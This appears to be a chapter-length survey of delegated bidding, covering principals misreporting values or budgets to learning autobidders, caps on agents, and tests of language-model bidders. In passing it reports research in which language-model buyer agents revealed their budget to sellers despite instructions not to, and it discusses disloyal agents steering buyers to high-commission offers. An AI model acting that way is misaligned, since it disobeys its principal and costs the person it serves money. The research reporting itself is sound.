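The principals' only decision is what to report to their agents. Kolumbus and Nisan call the arrangement manipulation-free if no principal can gain by misreporting when all the others report honestly.

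An arrangement can fail this test even when its agents are good. A regret-minimising agent does nearly as well as the best fixed action against whatever its rivals did, but this comparison holds the rivals' behaviour fixed. If Ana gave her agent a different report, it would act differently and the other agents would adapt. Her agent ignores this effect, but Ana can exploit it through her choice of report.

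A case outside auctions shows how. Two firms make the same product at a cost of $60 a unit, and the price is $120 minus $1 for every unit that they produce between them. Each firm reports its cost to an agent, which decides how much to produce. Scaled up to round numbers, Kolumbus and Nisan's results are:

| Costs reported by the two firms | Units produced | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
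| $60 and $60 (honest) | 20 and 20 | $80 | $400 and $400 |
| $45 and $60 | 30 and 15 | $75 | $450 and $225 |
| $48 and $48 | 24 and 24 | $72 | $288 and $288 |

When one firm understates its cost to its agent, the agent produces more, the price falls, and the other firm's agent cuts back. The other firm has the same incentive to understate. When both report a cost of $48, neither can gain by changing its report, but both earn less than if they had both been honest.

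A false report works like the commitments in Schelling's house example. The agent behaves as though its principal had different interests, and the rival's agent has to adjust. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that misreporting can help even a player who has one action that is best whatever the others do. Such a player gains from a false report whenever they would do better by committing to a different action first, provided the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports.

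### How a learning agent chooses its bids

Suppose Ana and Ben now sell cameras online and compete for the same advertising slot thousands of times a day. Each slot is worth $1 to Ana and 50 cents to Ben, and the winner pays the other's bid. Both use multiplicative-weights agents, which choose bids at random with probability proportional to each bid's weight. Ben's agent can bid 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 cents, and each bid starts with a weight of 1. After every auction, the agent calculates u, the amount in dollars that each of the six bids would have earned against Ana's bid, and multiplies that bid's weight by e^(ηu). The learning rate η controls how fast the agent reacts.

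This example uses a learning rate of 1, and Ana wins ties. If her agent bids 30 cents, Ben's agent would have earned 20 cents by bidding either 40 or 50 cents. The weights on those two bids rise to e^0.2, or about 1.22, and the chance of drawing each rises from 16.7 to 19.0 percent. If Ana's agent bids 60 cents, none of Ben's bids would have won, so every weight is multiplied by 1 and Ben's agent learns nothing from that auction.

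In practice the learning rate is much lower, typically around 1/√T for a run of T auctions, so a single result barely changes the weights.

### Why the losing agent stops learning

For Ben, bidding 50 cents is never worse than bidding less, so the weight on that bid never falls relative to the others and his agent keeps drawing it. Whenever Ben's agent bids 50 cents, Ana's agent loses if it bids less and earns her 50 cents if it bids more. Her agent's low bids therefore lose weight quickly, and it soon bids above 50 cents almost every time.

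From then on Ben's agent earns zero from every bid it can make, so its weights freeze while it still sometimes bids 10 or 20 cents. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens whenever two such agents with different values meet in repeated second-price auctions. In their simulation with values of $1 and 50 cents, the agent in Ana's position wins nearly every auction at an average price of about 27 cents, compared with the 50 cents it would pay if both agents bid their full values.

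Both agents are working properly. Ben's agent has no regret, because no bid up to 50 cents would have won. The seller bears the loss, and a principal can take advantage of this.

Suppose the slot is worth only 40 cents to Ana. If she reports this honestly, Ben's agent wins almost every time and she gains almost nothing. If she reports $1, the agents behave as before, so she wins at about 27 cents and gains 13 cents per auction, or $130 over 1,000 auctions. Ben then gets nothing, and the slot goes to Ana even though he values it more.

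Ana gains more the higher her report is. A very high report spreads her agent's bids over a wide range, with few below 50 cents. Ben's agent therefore learns even less, and its average bid falls towards 25 cents. The average cannot fall below that, because higher bids never have less weight than lower ones, so the average price is at least half of Ben's report.

This also limits the trick, because if Ben reports 90 cents, Ana will pay at least 45 cents for a slot worth 40 to her. She has to guess what Ben has reported to judge whether exaggerating will help her, whereas in an ordinary second-price auction she can bid honestly without knowing anything about him. Kolumbus and Nisan find a range of equilibria in the reporting game and no natural way to choose between them, so they cannot predict what the seller will earn.

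Similar behaviour appeared with another standard learning method, and in simulations of the second-price auctions that search engines use to sell several slots. But it depends on the same principal losing repeatedly. In the simulations in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026), where the slot was worth $1 to both bidders, multiplicative-weights agents did learn to bid their full value. With equal values, neither agent can settle on bids that always beat the other's.

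Varying the bidders' values can have the same effect. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which bidders drew new values for every auction. An agent in that setting sometimes faces strong rivals and sometimes weak ones, which is enough for it to learn to bid its value.

Learning speed also matters. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that the losing agent reaches its full value if it learns fast enough, relative to the winner's agent, to get there before the winner shuts it out. It does not reach its full value when the two agents learn at the same speed.

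A real advertising market has many bidders, and their values change from one query to the next. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the seller's loss to be smaller there than in their simulations, but they doubt it is safe to assume the loss is small.

### Why first-price auctions restore honesty

Under the first-price rule, Ana's agent pays what it bids, so it can gain by bidding lower. Say her value is $1 again and her agent drops to 30 cents. A bid of 40 cents would now have won at a profit for Ben's agent, so it raises the weight on that bid. Ana's agent starts losing and has to go back up. Because Ana's agent keeps testing lower bids, Ben's agent keeps learning, until both are bidding close to 50 cents and Ana wins almost every time.

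The principals therefore get the result of a second-price auction, in which bidders do best by reporting their true values. If Ana's value is 40 cents and she tells her agent it is $1, she wins at about 50 cents and loses about 10 cents each time.

| Ana's report when the slot is worth 40 cents to her and 50 to Ben | Average gain, second-price rule | Average gain, first-price rule |
|---|---|---|
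| 40 cents (honest) | About 0 | About 0 |
| $1 | 13 cents | −10 cents |

Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for mean-based agents, which almost never choose a bid whose past results are clearly worse than another's. Multiplicative-weights agents are mean-based. The proof also assumes that two agents compete for one item, that their values stay the same, that neither bids above its reported value, and that the long-run frequencies of their bids converge. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture from simulations that the last assumption is unnecessary for multiplicative-weights agents.

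Low regret alone is not enough. Suppose the slot is worth $1 to both principals, and their agents follow a schedule of identical bids, with both bidding 0, 46, 64 or 73 cents equally often. Each wins half the time and earns about 27 cents per auction. No fixed bid would have earned more, so neither agent has any regret, but the seller receives 46 cents on average instead of about $1. If either agent leaves the schedule, the other goes back to ordinary learning. Such agents are not mean-based, so the theorem does not cover them.

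Honesty also doesn't pay when the seller has two slots. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the upper one, and a click is worth $1 to each principal, so the two slots together are worth $1.50 for every click the upper slot gets. The higher bidder gets the upper slot, and each bidder pays their own bid per click.

In simulations, the agents repeatedly outbid each other by a small amount until their bids reach half the lower reported value. An agent then does equally well by taking the lower slot for free, so one drops its bid to zero and the climb starts again. A principal who reports a lower value makes this drop happen sooner, which keeps prices down for both principals.

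| | Principals' surplus | Seller's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of the auction itself | 50 cents and 50 cents | 33% |
| Learning agents, honest reports | 52 cents and 52 cents | 31% |
| Learning agents, strategic reports | 83 cents and 50 cents | 11% |

In the last case, one principal reports the highest possible value and the other reports about 54 cents. The first pays only about 17 cents a click for the upper slot, and the second gets the lower slot for almost nothing. Each would rather be the one reporting the high value, but if both report very high values, both lose money.

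These figures are less certain than the single-slot results. Kolumbus and Nisan calculated them from a formula that closely matches their simulations, but they have no proof that the agents must behave as the formula predicts.

### Making every bid matter

A seller who wants to keep the second-price rule needs a way to teach the losing agent. Aggarwal and colleagues propose mixing in a few auctions in which a bidder's exact bid always affects their result. In their "staircase" auction, the seller picks one of the two bidders by a coin flip. If values run from zero to $1, the chance that the chosen bidder gets the item equals their bid in dollars.

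One way to run it is to draw a random price between zero and $1 and sell at that price if the chosen bidder's bid is at least as high. When Ben is chosen, a bid of b earns him an average of 0.5b − b²/2 dollars. That comes to 12.5 cents if he bids his full 50 cents, 10.5 cents if he bids 30 and nothing if he bids zero. His agent can distinguish these bids by their average earnings, even if it loses every ordinary auction to Ana's agent.

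Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, when some auctions are randomised in this way, mean-based agents learn to bid their reported values, whatever their learning rates. Any gain from misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows. A small share of randomised auctions is enough, so the overall mechanism can stay very close to an ordinary second-price auction.

The randomised auctions, however, bring in little revenue. With values of $1 and 50 cents, half of them ignore Ana, and in half of those nobody gets the slot. Their average revenue is about 31 cents, compared with 50 cents from a second-price auction with honest bids. If one auction in twenty is randomised, the overall average after the agents have learned is about 49 cents, far more than 27 cents. But the rarer the randomised auctions are, the longer the agents take to learn, and the seller earns less in the meantime.

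Aggarwal and colleagues work out the best compromise for a seller who does not know the bidders' values. Compared with honest second-price bidding, a seller who keeps the same mixture over T auctions loses revenue of order T^(3/4), while one who starts with only randomised auctions and switches once to the second-price rule loses revenue of order √T. For a million auctions, these come to about 32,000 and 1,000, each multiplied by factors that depend on the details. Neither rate can be much improved.

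The switch works because Ben's agent is bidding 50 cents by the time it stops learning again. The seller has to fix the date of the switch in advance. Otherwise a principal might gain by bidding in a way that changes the date.

The analysis assumes that values stay fixed and that agents see what every possible bid would have earned. An advertiser who learns only whether they won has much less information.

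### When honesty pays

Whether honesty pays depends on the agent as well as on the auction. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general way to measure the temptation to misreport. Let a(r) be the action an agent takes when it receives the report r, and let v be the principal's true value. Let U(a) be the principal's expected surplus from action a, and let A be the set of actions that some report would produce. Then

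max over r of U(a(r)) − U(a(v)) = max over a in A of U(a) − U(a(v))

The left side is the most the principal can gain by misreporting. The right side is the gap between the action the agent takes after an honest report and the best action any report could make it take. The two are equal because choosing a report amounts to choosing an action in A.

Dube calls the gap on the right within-range regret. It compares the agent's bid only with bids that some report from the principal would produce, whereas ordinary regret compares it with every possible bid. An agent that bids $10 whatever its principal tells it may have high ordinary regret, but it has no within-range regret, because lying to it doesn't change its bid. In 60,000 random games, Dube found that within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret in 58 percent of cases.

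Honesty is therefore best for the principal exactly when the agent already picks the action that is best for the principal, out of those the principal could steer it towards. An agent is loyal if it picks the best action for the principal out of all those open to it.

In a simple case, Ana's agent bids whatever value she reports. The camera is worth $100 to her, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $100, as in the first-price example at the start.

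| Ana's report | Average surplus, first-price rule | Average surplus, second-price rule |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $25 | $37.50 |
| $80 | $16 | $48 |
| $100 (honest) | $0 | $50 |

Under the first-price rule, the agent's within-range regret is $25, and Ana should report $50. Under the second-price rule it is zero, and she should be honest. This reverses the result for learning agents:

| | Agent bids the reported value | Two learning agents, one item |
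|---|---|---|
| First-price rule | Report less than the true value | Be honest |
| Second-price rule | Be honest | Exaggerating can pay |

In a first-price auction, a bidder needs to shade her bid, meaning bid less than the item is worth to her. An agent that simply bids the value she reports leaves the shading to her, while a learning agent does it for her, starting from that value. In a second-price auction, shading is unnecessary, so she can report her true value to an agent that simply bids it. With learning agents, a false report is worthwhile even in a second-price auction because it changes how much the rival's agent learns. eBay's software essentially bids the reported value under the second-price rule, so its users still have good reason to report their true maximum.

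The identity is of limited use because it holds the rivals' actions fixed, whereas in Kolumbus and Nisan's auctions Ana's report changes what Ben's agent bids. It applies there only if we treat an agent's whole course of learning and bidding as a single action and include the rival's reactions in the payoff. The equation is then still true, but finding the best report is as hard as before. Dube acknowledges that the identity generalises and renames Kolumbus and Nisan's reversal, and claims nothing more for it.

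The identity separates how well an agent bids from how well it responds to an honest report. Huang and colleagues assumed that bidders would answer a language-model proxy truthfully, and the identity shows that doing so is best for bidders exactly when the proxy is loyal. Dube then applies the identity to limits placed on agents, with tests on language models.

### Misreporting a budget or a target

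Most advertisers report a budget or a target cost per sale to their autobidder, but not a value. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) shows that an advertiser can win more by understating its budget, even though this leaves its agent with less to spend.

In the model, advertisers report their limits, and the autobidders then adjust to each other until none can win more without breaking its limit. Several outcomes may satisfy this condition. An auction passes the test only if an advertiser's worst outcome after an honest report is at least as good as the best outcome after any false one.

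Their example uses second-price auctions for four queries. Ana's true budget is $20 and Ben's is $49.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ana | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Value to Ben | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |

Each autobidder multiplies all of its principal's values by one number and bids the results. Among the possible outcomes are these:

| Ana's reported budget | Multipliers (Ana, Ben) | Queries Ana wins | Ana pays |
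|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.7, 0.91 | 1 and 2 | $19.11 |
| $20 | 1, 0.4 | 1, 2 and 3 | $18.40 |
| $10 | 1, 0.217 | 1, 2 and 3 | $10.00 |
| $10 | 0.54, 1.107 | 1 | $1.11 |

Alimohammadi and colleagues compare the outcomes in the first and third rows. If Ana reports her true budget of $20, she may win only two queries, because Ben's agent bids $22.75 on the third and she cannot afford it on top of the other two. If she reports $10, she may win three, because Ben's agent bids low enough that they cost her only $10 in total. Ben's agent cannot raise its multiplier enough to win the third query, because the third and fourth would cost Ben $50 at Ana's bids, and he has $49.

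The second-price auction therefore fails the test, but $10 is not necessarily a good report. It could leave Ana with a single query worth $2.10, as in the last row. Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the three-query outcome as the only one possible after that report, but the last row meets the same conditions. The second row shows that she might also have won three queries by reporting honestly.

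They prove that first-price auctions also fail the test, for both budgets and target costs. The same is true of any auction that is truthful for ordinary surplus-maximising bidders, treats all bidders alike and gives the same result when every bid is multiplied by the same number. Randomising such an auction will not make advertisers honest about their limits.

In a first-price auction, advertisers can safely be honest with their autobidders if every autobidder has to bid the same multiple of value on all queries. But bidding this way is not the best strategy in a first-price auction, and advertisers might get around the restriction by splitting a campaign into several with different limits. With two advertisers, honesty can also be safe if their values rise and fall closely together across queries. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that advertisers have less reason to misreport when competition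 is intense on all queries.

Liaw and Zhu (2025) argue in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that the test is too strict, because it compares an unlucky outcome of an honest report with a lucky outcome of a false one. A cautious advertiser would compare the worst outcome of each report, and an optimistic one would compare the best. They prove that under either comparison, an advertiser with a target cost gains nothing in second-price auctions by reporting a lower target than the true one.

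Their proof covers any number of advertisers if autobidders can bid freely on each query, but only two if each autobidder must use a single multiplier across all queries. The proof for any number of advertisers also relies on outcomes in which the winners bid without limit so that nobody can outbid them, and real autobidders may never reach such bids. Liaw and Zhu leave out reports above the true target because these could make an advertiser overspend. They do not study budgets, so Ana's example remains open.

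An advertiser who cannot predict which outcome the autobidders will reach has little reason to understate a target cost, at least under the second-price rule. It is less clear what the platform can promise in return. Much of the theory of online bidding treats an agent's competitors as part of a fixed environment. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026) notes that many advertisers now use agents supplied by the platform itself, which all adapt to each other, and examines what guarantees the platform can still give each advertiser.

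## What caps and budgets do to an agent's bidding

Ana gets the best result from being honest with her agent only if the agent then bids in her interest. If it might not, she can limit what it bids. A cap is the most an agent may bid in one auction. A budget usually limits total spending over many auctions, but economists who study a single auction also use "budget" to mean a cap on one bid.

### Why a principal limits an agent

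An agent may be keener to win than its principal. The usual example in economics is a manager who bids for assets on a firm's behalf and enjoys running a bigger business, even if it is no more profitable. A value-maximising autobidder has a similar bias because its objective gives no weight to unspent money. Without a limit, nothing in that objective stops it from bidding higher.

An agent may also make mistakes. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small reasoning models (language models that write out their reasoning before they answer) an item's value and a menu of five or seven possible bids, each with its chance of winning. The models had to pick the bid with the highest expected surplus under the first-price rule. Their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. In scenarios based on eBay prices, with reasoning limited to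 768 tokens (word fragments), these errors cost 7 to 17 percent of the surplus that exact calculation would have earned.

The errors mostly disappeared when the models had more room to reason, which weakens the case for a cap. Every bid on the menu was also below the item's value, so a cap set at the value would not have prevented any of these errors.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language-model buyers kept to generous budgets but sometimes accepted deals that exceeded tight ones. Some of the tight budgets were below the seller's cost, so the agent should have ended the negotiation without a deal.

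### When a simple budget is the best limit

*Optimally constraining a bidder using a simple budget* (Burkett, 2016) studies a firm that sends a manager to an auction. The manager knows what the asset is worth, while the firm knows only how likely each value is. Suppose the manager's own value for the asset is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million. The asset is worth 80 percent of that to the firm, and the other 20 percent comes from the manager's enjoyment of running it. In a second-price auction, the manager bids their own value, which is always more than the asset is worth to the firm.

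Suppose the firm sets a cap of c. Raising it slightly matters only if the manager wants to bid more than c and the highest rival bid is just above c. The firm then pays about c and gets an asset worth, on average, 80 percent of the midpoint between c and $100 million. It should keep raising the cap until these amounts are equal:

c = 0.8 × (c + 100)/2

which gives a cap of $66.7 million. In general, if t is the manager's value and β(t) is the amount by which it exceeds the firm's, the best cap in a second-price auction satisfies

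c = E[t − β(t) | t ≥ c]

The right side is the asset's average value to the firm in the cases where the cap binds. If the highest rival bid is also equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million, the firm does as follows:

| Arrangement | Firm's average surplus |
|---|---|
| Firm bids without the manager's knowledge | $8.0 million |
| Manager bids with no cap | $10.0 million |
| Manager bids with a cap of $66.7 million | $10.4 million |
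| Firm bids with the manager's knowledge | $10.7 million |

The cap recovers a little over half of what the manager's bias costs the firm. But the manager still overbids whenever their value is below the cap, and the firm sometimes loses an asset it values at $80 million because the bidding passed the $66.7 million cap.

Burkett proves that, under certain conditions, a more elaborate contract cannot do better. The proof applies to many auction formats and covers contracts that attach wasteful paperwork to some bids, which burdens both sides equally, and contracts that pay the manager bonuses for bidding differently. It assumes that both sides care only about average results, that the manager is better informed and values the asset more than the firm does, and that the firm can commit to the contract.

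The remaining conditions concern how the bias varies. Let F(t) be the probability that the manager's value is below t, and f(t) the density of that value, which measures how common values near t are. For a cap to beat contracts with paperwork, F(t) + β(t)f(t) must never fall as t rises towards the cap. For it to beat contracts with bonuses, F(t) − β(t)f(t) must also never fall over that range, and a further technical condition must hold above the cap. The example meets all these conditions.

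A cap may not be the firm's best rule if the manager's bias changes abruptly with the asset's value. Suppose the manager greatly overvalues assets in the low $40 millions but hardly overvalues those near $50 million. The firm may do better by banning all bids between $40 million and $50 million. A manager who would have bid $43 million then bids $40 million, while one who would have bid $48 million bids $50 million.

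The theorem also excludes contracts under which the manager pays the firm. *Essays on Auction Theory* (Burkett, 2012) shows that such a charge can remove the bias completely. If the manager in the example must pay $1.25 for every dollar of the price, they will bid only $80 million for an asset they value at $100 million, the same amount the firm would bid.

Few managers could pay such a charge, but a program can bid as if it were paying one by counting each dollar spent as $1.25. A principal who knows the size of an agent's bias and can edit its goal should therefore correct the goal. A cap is more useful when she can't measure the bias or can't change the program.

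### How people set budgets

The right cap depends on the auction's payment rule. A manager in a first-price auction already shades their bid, so a cap of $66.7 million would rarely bind. In Burkett (2015), *Endogenous budget constraints in auctions*, principals choose caps with the payment rule in mind. Earlier models treated budgets as fixed, and in them first-price auctions raised more money than second-price auctions, where bids are higher and budgets limited them more often. When principals choose the budgets and the bidders' information is independent, this difference disappears.

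Ausubel, Burkett and Filiz-Ozbay (2017), in *An experiment on auctions with endogenous budget constraints*, tested whether people adjust their caps in this way. Students set caps for bidders to whom the item was worth 2.5 times as much as it was to the students themselves. They knew only the highest value the item could have for them. Some of the bidders were other students, and some were programs. Burkett's dissertation reports how much the caps rose for each extra dollar of that highest value:

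| | Theory | Human bidders | Computerised bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 63 cents | 74 cents | 90 cents |
| First-price auction | 27 cents | 43 cents | 40 cents |

The students set lower caps in first-price auctions, as the theory predicts, but their caps were too high in every version. The experiment could not show why. One possible reason is that in a second-price auction, a cap that is too high costs the principal money only if their own bidder and the rival both bid high, so the harm is slow to appear.

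### What a limit does to honesty

In Burkett's model, the principal sets the limit to correct a biased agent. A limit can also come from an employer, a platform or the software's developer, and it can constrain an agent that was already bidding well. Ana may then want to get around the limit by giving a false report.

Dube proves that no limit can do all of the following:

- displace the best bid, so that an honest report no longer leads to it
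- keep honest reporting optimal
- leave the best bid reachable through some report.

Let R be the set of bids Ana could get her agent to place by choosing her report, and let b* be the single best bid in R. The limit removes some of these bids and adds none, leaving a smaller set R′.

1. Suppose b* is still in R′. It is better than every other bid in R, so it is also better than every other bid in R′.
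2. Suppose honest reporting is also optimal. An honest report must then lead to a bid as good as any in R′, and therefore as good as b*.
3. No other bid is as good as b*, so an honest report leads to b*. The limit has not displaced it.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and takes the rivals' bids as fixed. Like Dube's identity for misreporting, it is mainly useful for showing where a cost arises.

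Suppose Ana is bidding in a first-price auction for an item worth $200 to her, and her only rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from zero to $300. A bid of b wins with probability b/300, so her expected surplus is (200 − b) × b/300. Her best bid is $100, which gives her an expected surplus of about $33.33. Her agent bids half of whatever value she reports, so she should report $200.

With a soft cap that leaves the first $40 of a bid unchanged and keeps only 40 percent of anything above it, the agent's $100 bid becomes 40 + 0.4 × 60, or $64, and Ana's expected surplus falls to $29.0. If she reports $380 instead, the agent bids $190, the cap reduces this to $100, and her expected surplus returns to $33.3.

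A hard cap of $64 also lowers the agent's bid from $100 to $64. Ana can't get a higher bid by changing her report, so she has no reason to exaggerate, but she loses the same $4.3. The table also shows a mixed limit, the soft cap with a ceiling of $80.

| Limit | Surplus after an honest report | Best report | Gain from misreporting | Loss that no report can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $33.3 | $200 | $0 | $0 |
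| Soft cap | $29.0 | $380 | $4.3 | $0 |
| Soft cap with $80 ceiling | $29.0 | $280 | $3.0 | $1.3 |
| Hard cap of $64 | $29.0 | $200 | $0 | $4.3 |

Each limit costs an honest principal $4.3, and the designs differ only in how much of this she can recover by exaggerating her value. A percentage limit has the same weakness as the soft cap. If the agent may bid at most 40 percent of the reported value and the best bid is half the true value, Ana can report 1.25 times her value and get the best bid.

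Exaggerating is also risky, because Ana can get the amount right only if she knows the formula and notices when it changes. If the platform removes the soft cap without telling her, her report of $380 leads to a bid of $190, and her expected surplus drops to $6.3.

A soft limit may have no effect if every principal exaggerates the value they report. Dube considers a second-price auction in which each agent bids the reported value and the limit still lets every principal reach their best bid, and shows that exaggerated reports under the limit can produce the same winners and prices as honest reports without it.

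In other settings, a limit that looks harmless for each agent can hurt them all. In Dube's example, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. They get 4 each if both choose the stag, but a hunter who chooses it alone gets nothing. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If each hunter thinks the other is equally likely to choose either, each should choose the hare, so removing the stag option seems harmless. But removing it also prevents them from agreeing to hunt the stag, which lowers their highest possible combined payoff from 8 to 6.

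### The test on language models

Dube ran the soft-cap example on 25 language models from five providers in July 2026. Each model's task was to maximise its client's expected surplus in the first-price auction just described. Dube did not tell the models about the cap, and used software to apply it to the bids they returned. Each model received 25 reports, from $50 to $650 in steps of $25. For five true values, Dube compared the surplus from an honest report with the highest surplus from any of the 25.

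Exaggerating paid with every model. Seventeen of them bid exactly half the reported value, rounded and up to a ceiling of $300, for all 25 reports, so their results were identical:

| True value | $100 | $150 | $200 | $250 | $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | $125 | $250 | $375 | $500 | $600 |
| Gain from exaggerating | $0.12 | $1.47 | $4.32 | $8.67 | $14.40 |
| Gain as a share of the best possible surplus | 1% | 8% | 13% | 17% | 19% |

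On average, the best report was 1.76 times the true value and gained $5.79. The other eight models gave smaller average gains, between $2.24 and $5.77. Some of them bid less precisely, so exaggerating recovered less.

The test shows that many current models can find the best bid in a simple first-price auction. Once a model does that, the gain from exaggerating follows by arithmetic from the cap Dube chose. No people took part, so the test does not show whether real principals would discover that exaggerating helps. Dube also applies the theorem to models' safety training, which might reward users for rewording their requests. This is an interpretation, since the only limit tested was the imposed cap.

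In the first-price auction, Ana already has a reason to misreport her value if her agent bids whatever she reports. Dube therefore repeated the test under the second-price rule, with one model from each of the five providers. All five models bid the reported value, so without the cap Ana would have done best to report her true value. With the cap, the best report averaged 1.54 times the true value.

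For an item worth $200, the cap cut the bid to $104. The models' bids went no higher than $300, which the cap cut to $144, so exaggerating could not restore the best bid of $200. The principal still had a reason to exaggerate in this case, because doing so raised the expected surplus from $51.3 to $61.4, but that was less than the $66.7 expected without a cap.

### Limits before and after the agent chooses

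The soft cap changed the bid after the model had chosen it. Dube also gave five models the permitted bids in advance, as a menu of a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reported value. Four chose half, so their principals had nothing to gain by misreporting. GPT-4o usually chose three quarters, and its principal could gain an average of $9.39 by reporting about two thirds of the true value.

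Dube concludes that limits keep people honest when the agent chooses from the permitted bids, but encourage exaggeration when something else alters the bid afterwards. The comparison is less clear than it sounds, because the menu always included the best bid for an honest report, while the soft cap displaced it. Since the menu didn't stop a capable model from doing anything useful, the theorem implies that it could keep honesty optimal without any loss.

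In another version, Dube told the models the soft cap's formula and asked them to allow for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 worked out almost exactly how much to raise their bids, so their principals could report honestly. But this also undid the cap, so whoever imposed it would have achieved nothing. The other three models overcorrected, and their principals gained more by misreporting than when the models knew nothing about the cap.

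A hard cap is easier to account for, and knowing about it in advance can help an agent choose where to bid. Suppose Ana's agent can enter only one of two first-price auctions. One is the auction above, for an item worth $200 to her. The other is for an item worth $112 to her, against a rival whose bid is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100.

| | Item worth $200 | Item worth $112 |
|---|---|---|
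| Best bid without a cap | $100 | $56 |
| Expected surplus without a cap | $33.3 | $31.4 |
| Expected surplus with a hard cap of $64 | $29.0 | $31.4 |

An agent that doesn't know about the cap enters the auction for the $200 item and ends up with $29.0, while one that knows about it picks the other auction and expects $31.4.

### Choosing a price limit

A cap does no harm if it is at least as high as any bid a good agent would make. In a second-price auction where the bidder knows her value, the highest such bid is that value, so Ana loses nothing by capping her agent at $100, her value for the camera. In a first-price auction, the cap can be lower.

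Suppose Ana's agent bids in many first-price auctions like the one above. Each item is equally likely to be worth $100, $150, $200, $250 or $300 to her, and only the agent knows how much each one is worth. The best bids range from $50 to $150. When the agent goes wrong, it bids as much as it can, up to $300.

| Hard cap | Average surplus when the agent bids well | Average surplus when it goes wrong |
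|---|---|---|
| None | $37.5 | −$100 |
| $150 | $37.5 | $25 |
| $100 | $35.4 | $33.3 |

The $150 cap gives Ana most of the protection at no cost. Lowering it to $100 costs her $2.10 each time the agent bids well and saves her $8.30 each time it goes wrong, so lowering it is worthwhile only if the agent goes wrong more than one time in five.

A cap should therefore be low enough to block some good bids if the agent often bids too high by mistake, or if it consistently overvalues winning, like Burkett's manager. Even if the agent rarely goes wrong, Ana may want a cap this low if she can't afford a large loss. For example, if the $140 in her account has to cover the rent, missing a few good purchases may be better than an overdraft.

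A bidder should cap her agent's spending at a fixed amount that doesn't rise with the value she reports, and have something other than the language model enforce it. For example, a payment card with a $100 limit would decline any larger purchase. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 configurations of shopping agents, which kept to a stated maximum 85 percent of the time. When asked to spend "around" some amount, they landed in the intended range only 49 percent of the time, often because they spent too little.

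An agent choosing between auctions can plan better if it knows its cap, but an agent that haggles may reveal the cap to the seller. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, many buyer agents readily told the seller their budget, although they were instructed not to unless strictly necessary, and some then overpaid. If the agent will be haggling, Ana may do better to give it a lower target and set the real limit only on the card.

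## Whose interest the agent serves, and how well

A $100 cap stops Ana's agent from paying $140 for a camera, but not from paying $98 when it could have paid $70. What she pays below the cap depends on the agent's loyalty and skill. A loyal agent does the best it can for its principal, so the principal can safely be honest with it. A skilled agent has better options because it finds more offers and bargains better.

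Suppose Ana can win the camera at auction for $81 or buy the same model on another site for $70. Two dealers also sell it, one for $88 and the other for $98. Both pay a commission to any agent that brings them a buyer, and the $98 dealer pays a larger one. A skilled agent finds all four offers, while a weak agent finds only the auction and the $88 dealer.

| | Skilled agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
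| Loyal | Pays $70, surplus $30 | Pays $81, surplus $19 |
| Disloyal (wants the commission) | Pays $98, surplus $2 | Pays $88, surplus $12 |

Making the agent more skilled earns Ana $11 if it is loyal and costs her $10 if it isn't. eBay's bidding software is a loyal but weak agent, since it can't look for the same camera elsewhere.

### Agents supplied by the platform

eBay's revenue rises with the selling price, so the company that bids for Ana gains when she pays more. *When Snipers Become Predators* (2003) warned that agents supplied by an auctioneer tend to have incentives closer to the seller's, and that on the auction site Ubid the auctioneer was often the seller. The auctioneer's software also holds every maximum. If eBay broke its own published rule and charged Ana $99 for the camera, she would probably assume that somebody else had bid $98.

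Advertisers rely even more on the platform when it also bids for them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes platforms that sell space in their own products, run the auctions and bid on advertisers' behalf. The platform pursues each advertiser's goal while protecting its own revenue. These aims partly coincide, since irritating ads drive users away, and platforms charge less for an ad that suits the person seeing it. But the same platform bids for advertisers who compete with each other. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of bidding, leaves the relationships between advertisers to later research.

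In *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), who both worked at Google, study a platform that announces a minimum price and may raise it after seeing the bids. They compare an advertiser who reports the most it will pay for any one sale with one who reports a target for the average cost.

Say that each sale is worth $20 to an advertiser with no competitors. Ten sales are available at up to $1 each, another ten at between $1 and $2, and so on. Their model then gives these results:

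| Advertiser's report | Minimum price | Sales | Advertiser pays | Advertiser's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most $20 for any sale | None | 200 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| At most $20 for any sale | $20 | 200 | $4,000 | $0 |
| $10 on average | None | 200 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $10 on average | $6 | 180 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| $10 on average | $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the advertiser reports a maximum, the platform can double its revenue by raising the minimum to $20. If the advertiser reports a target, a higher minimum raises the cost of the cheap sales, so the agent has to give up some expensive ones to keep the average at $10, and the platform earns less. An advertiser who distrusts the platform should therefore report a target. If it had to report a maximum, its best choice would be $10, which would bring 100 sales and a surplus of $1,000.

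This reassurance covers only the case of a single advertiser. Mehta and Perlroth show that a distrustful advertiser still prefers a target when there are several advertisers, but they could not work out what the platform would earn, so they do not show that the platform would leave the minimum unchanged. They add that clear reporting, experiments and outside audits can also keep a platform to its announced rules.

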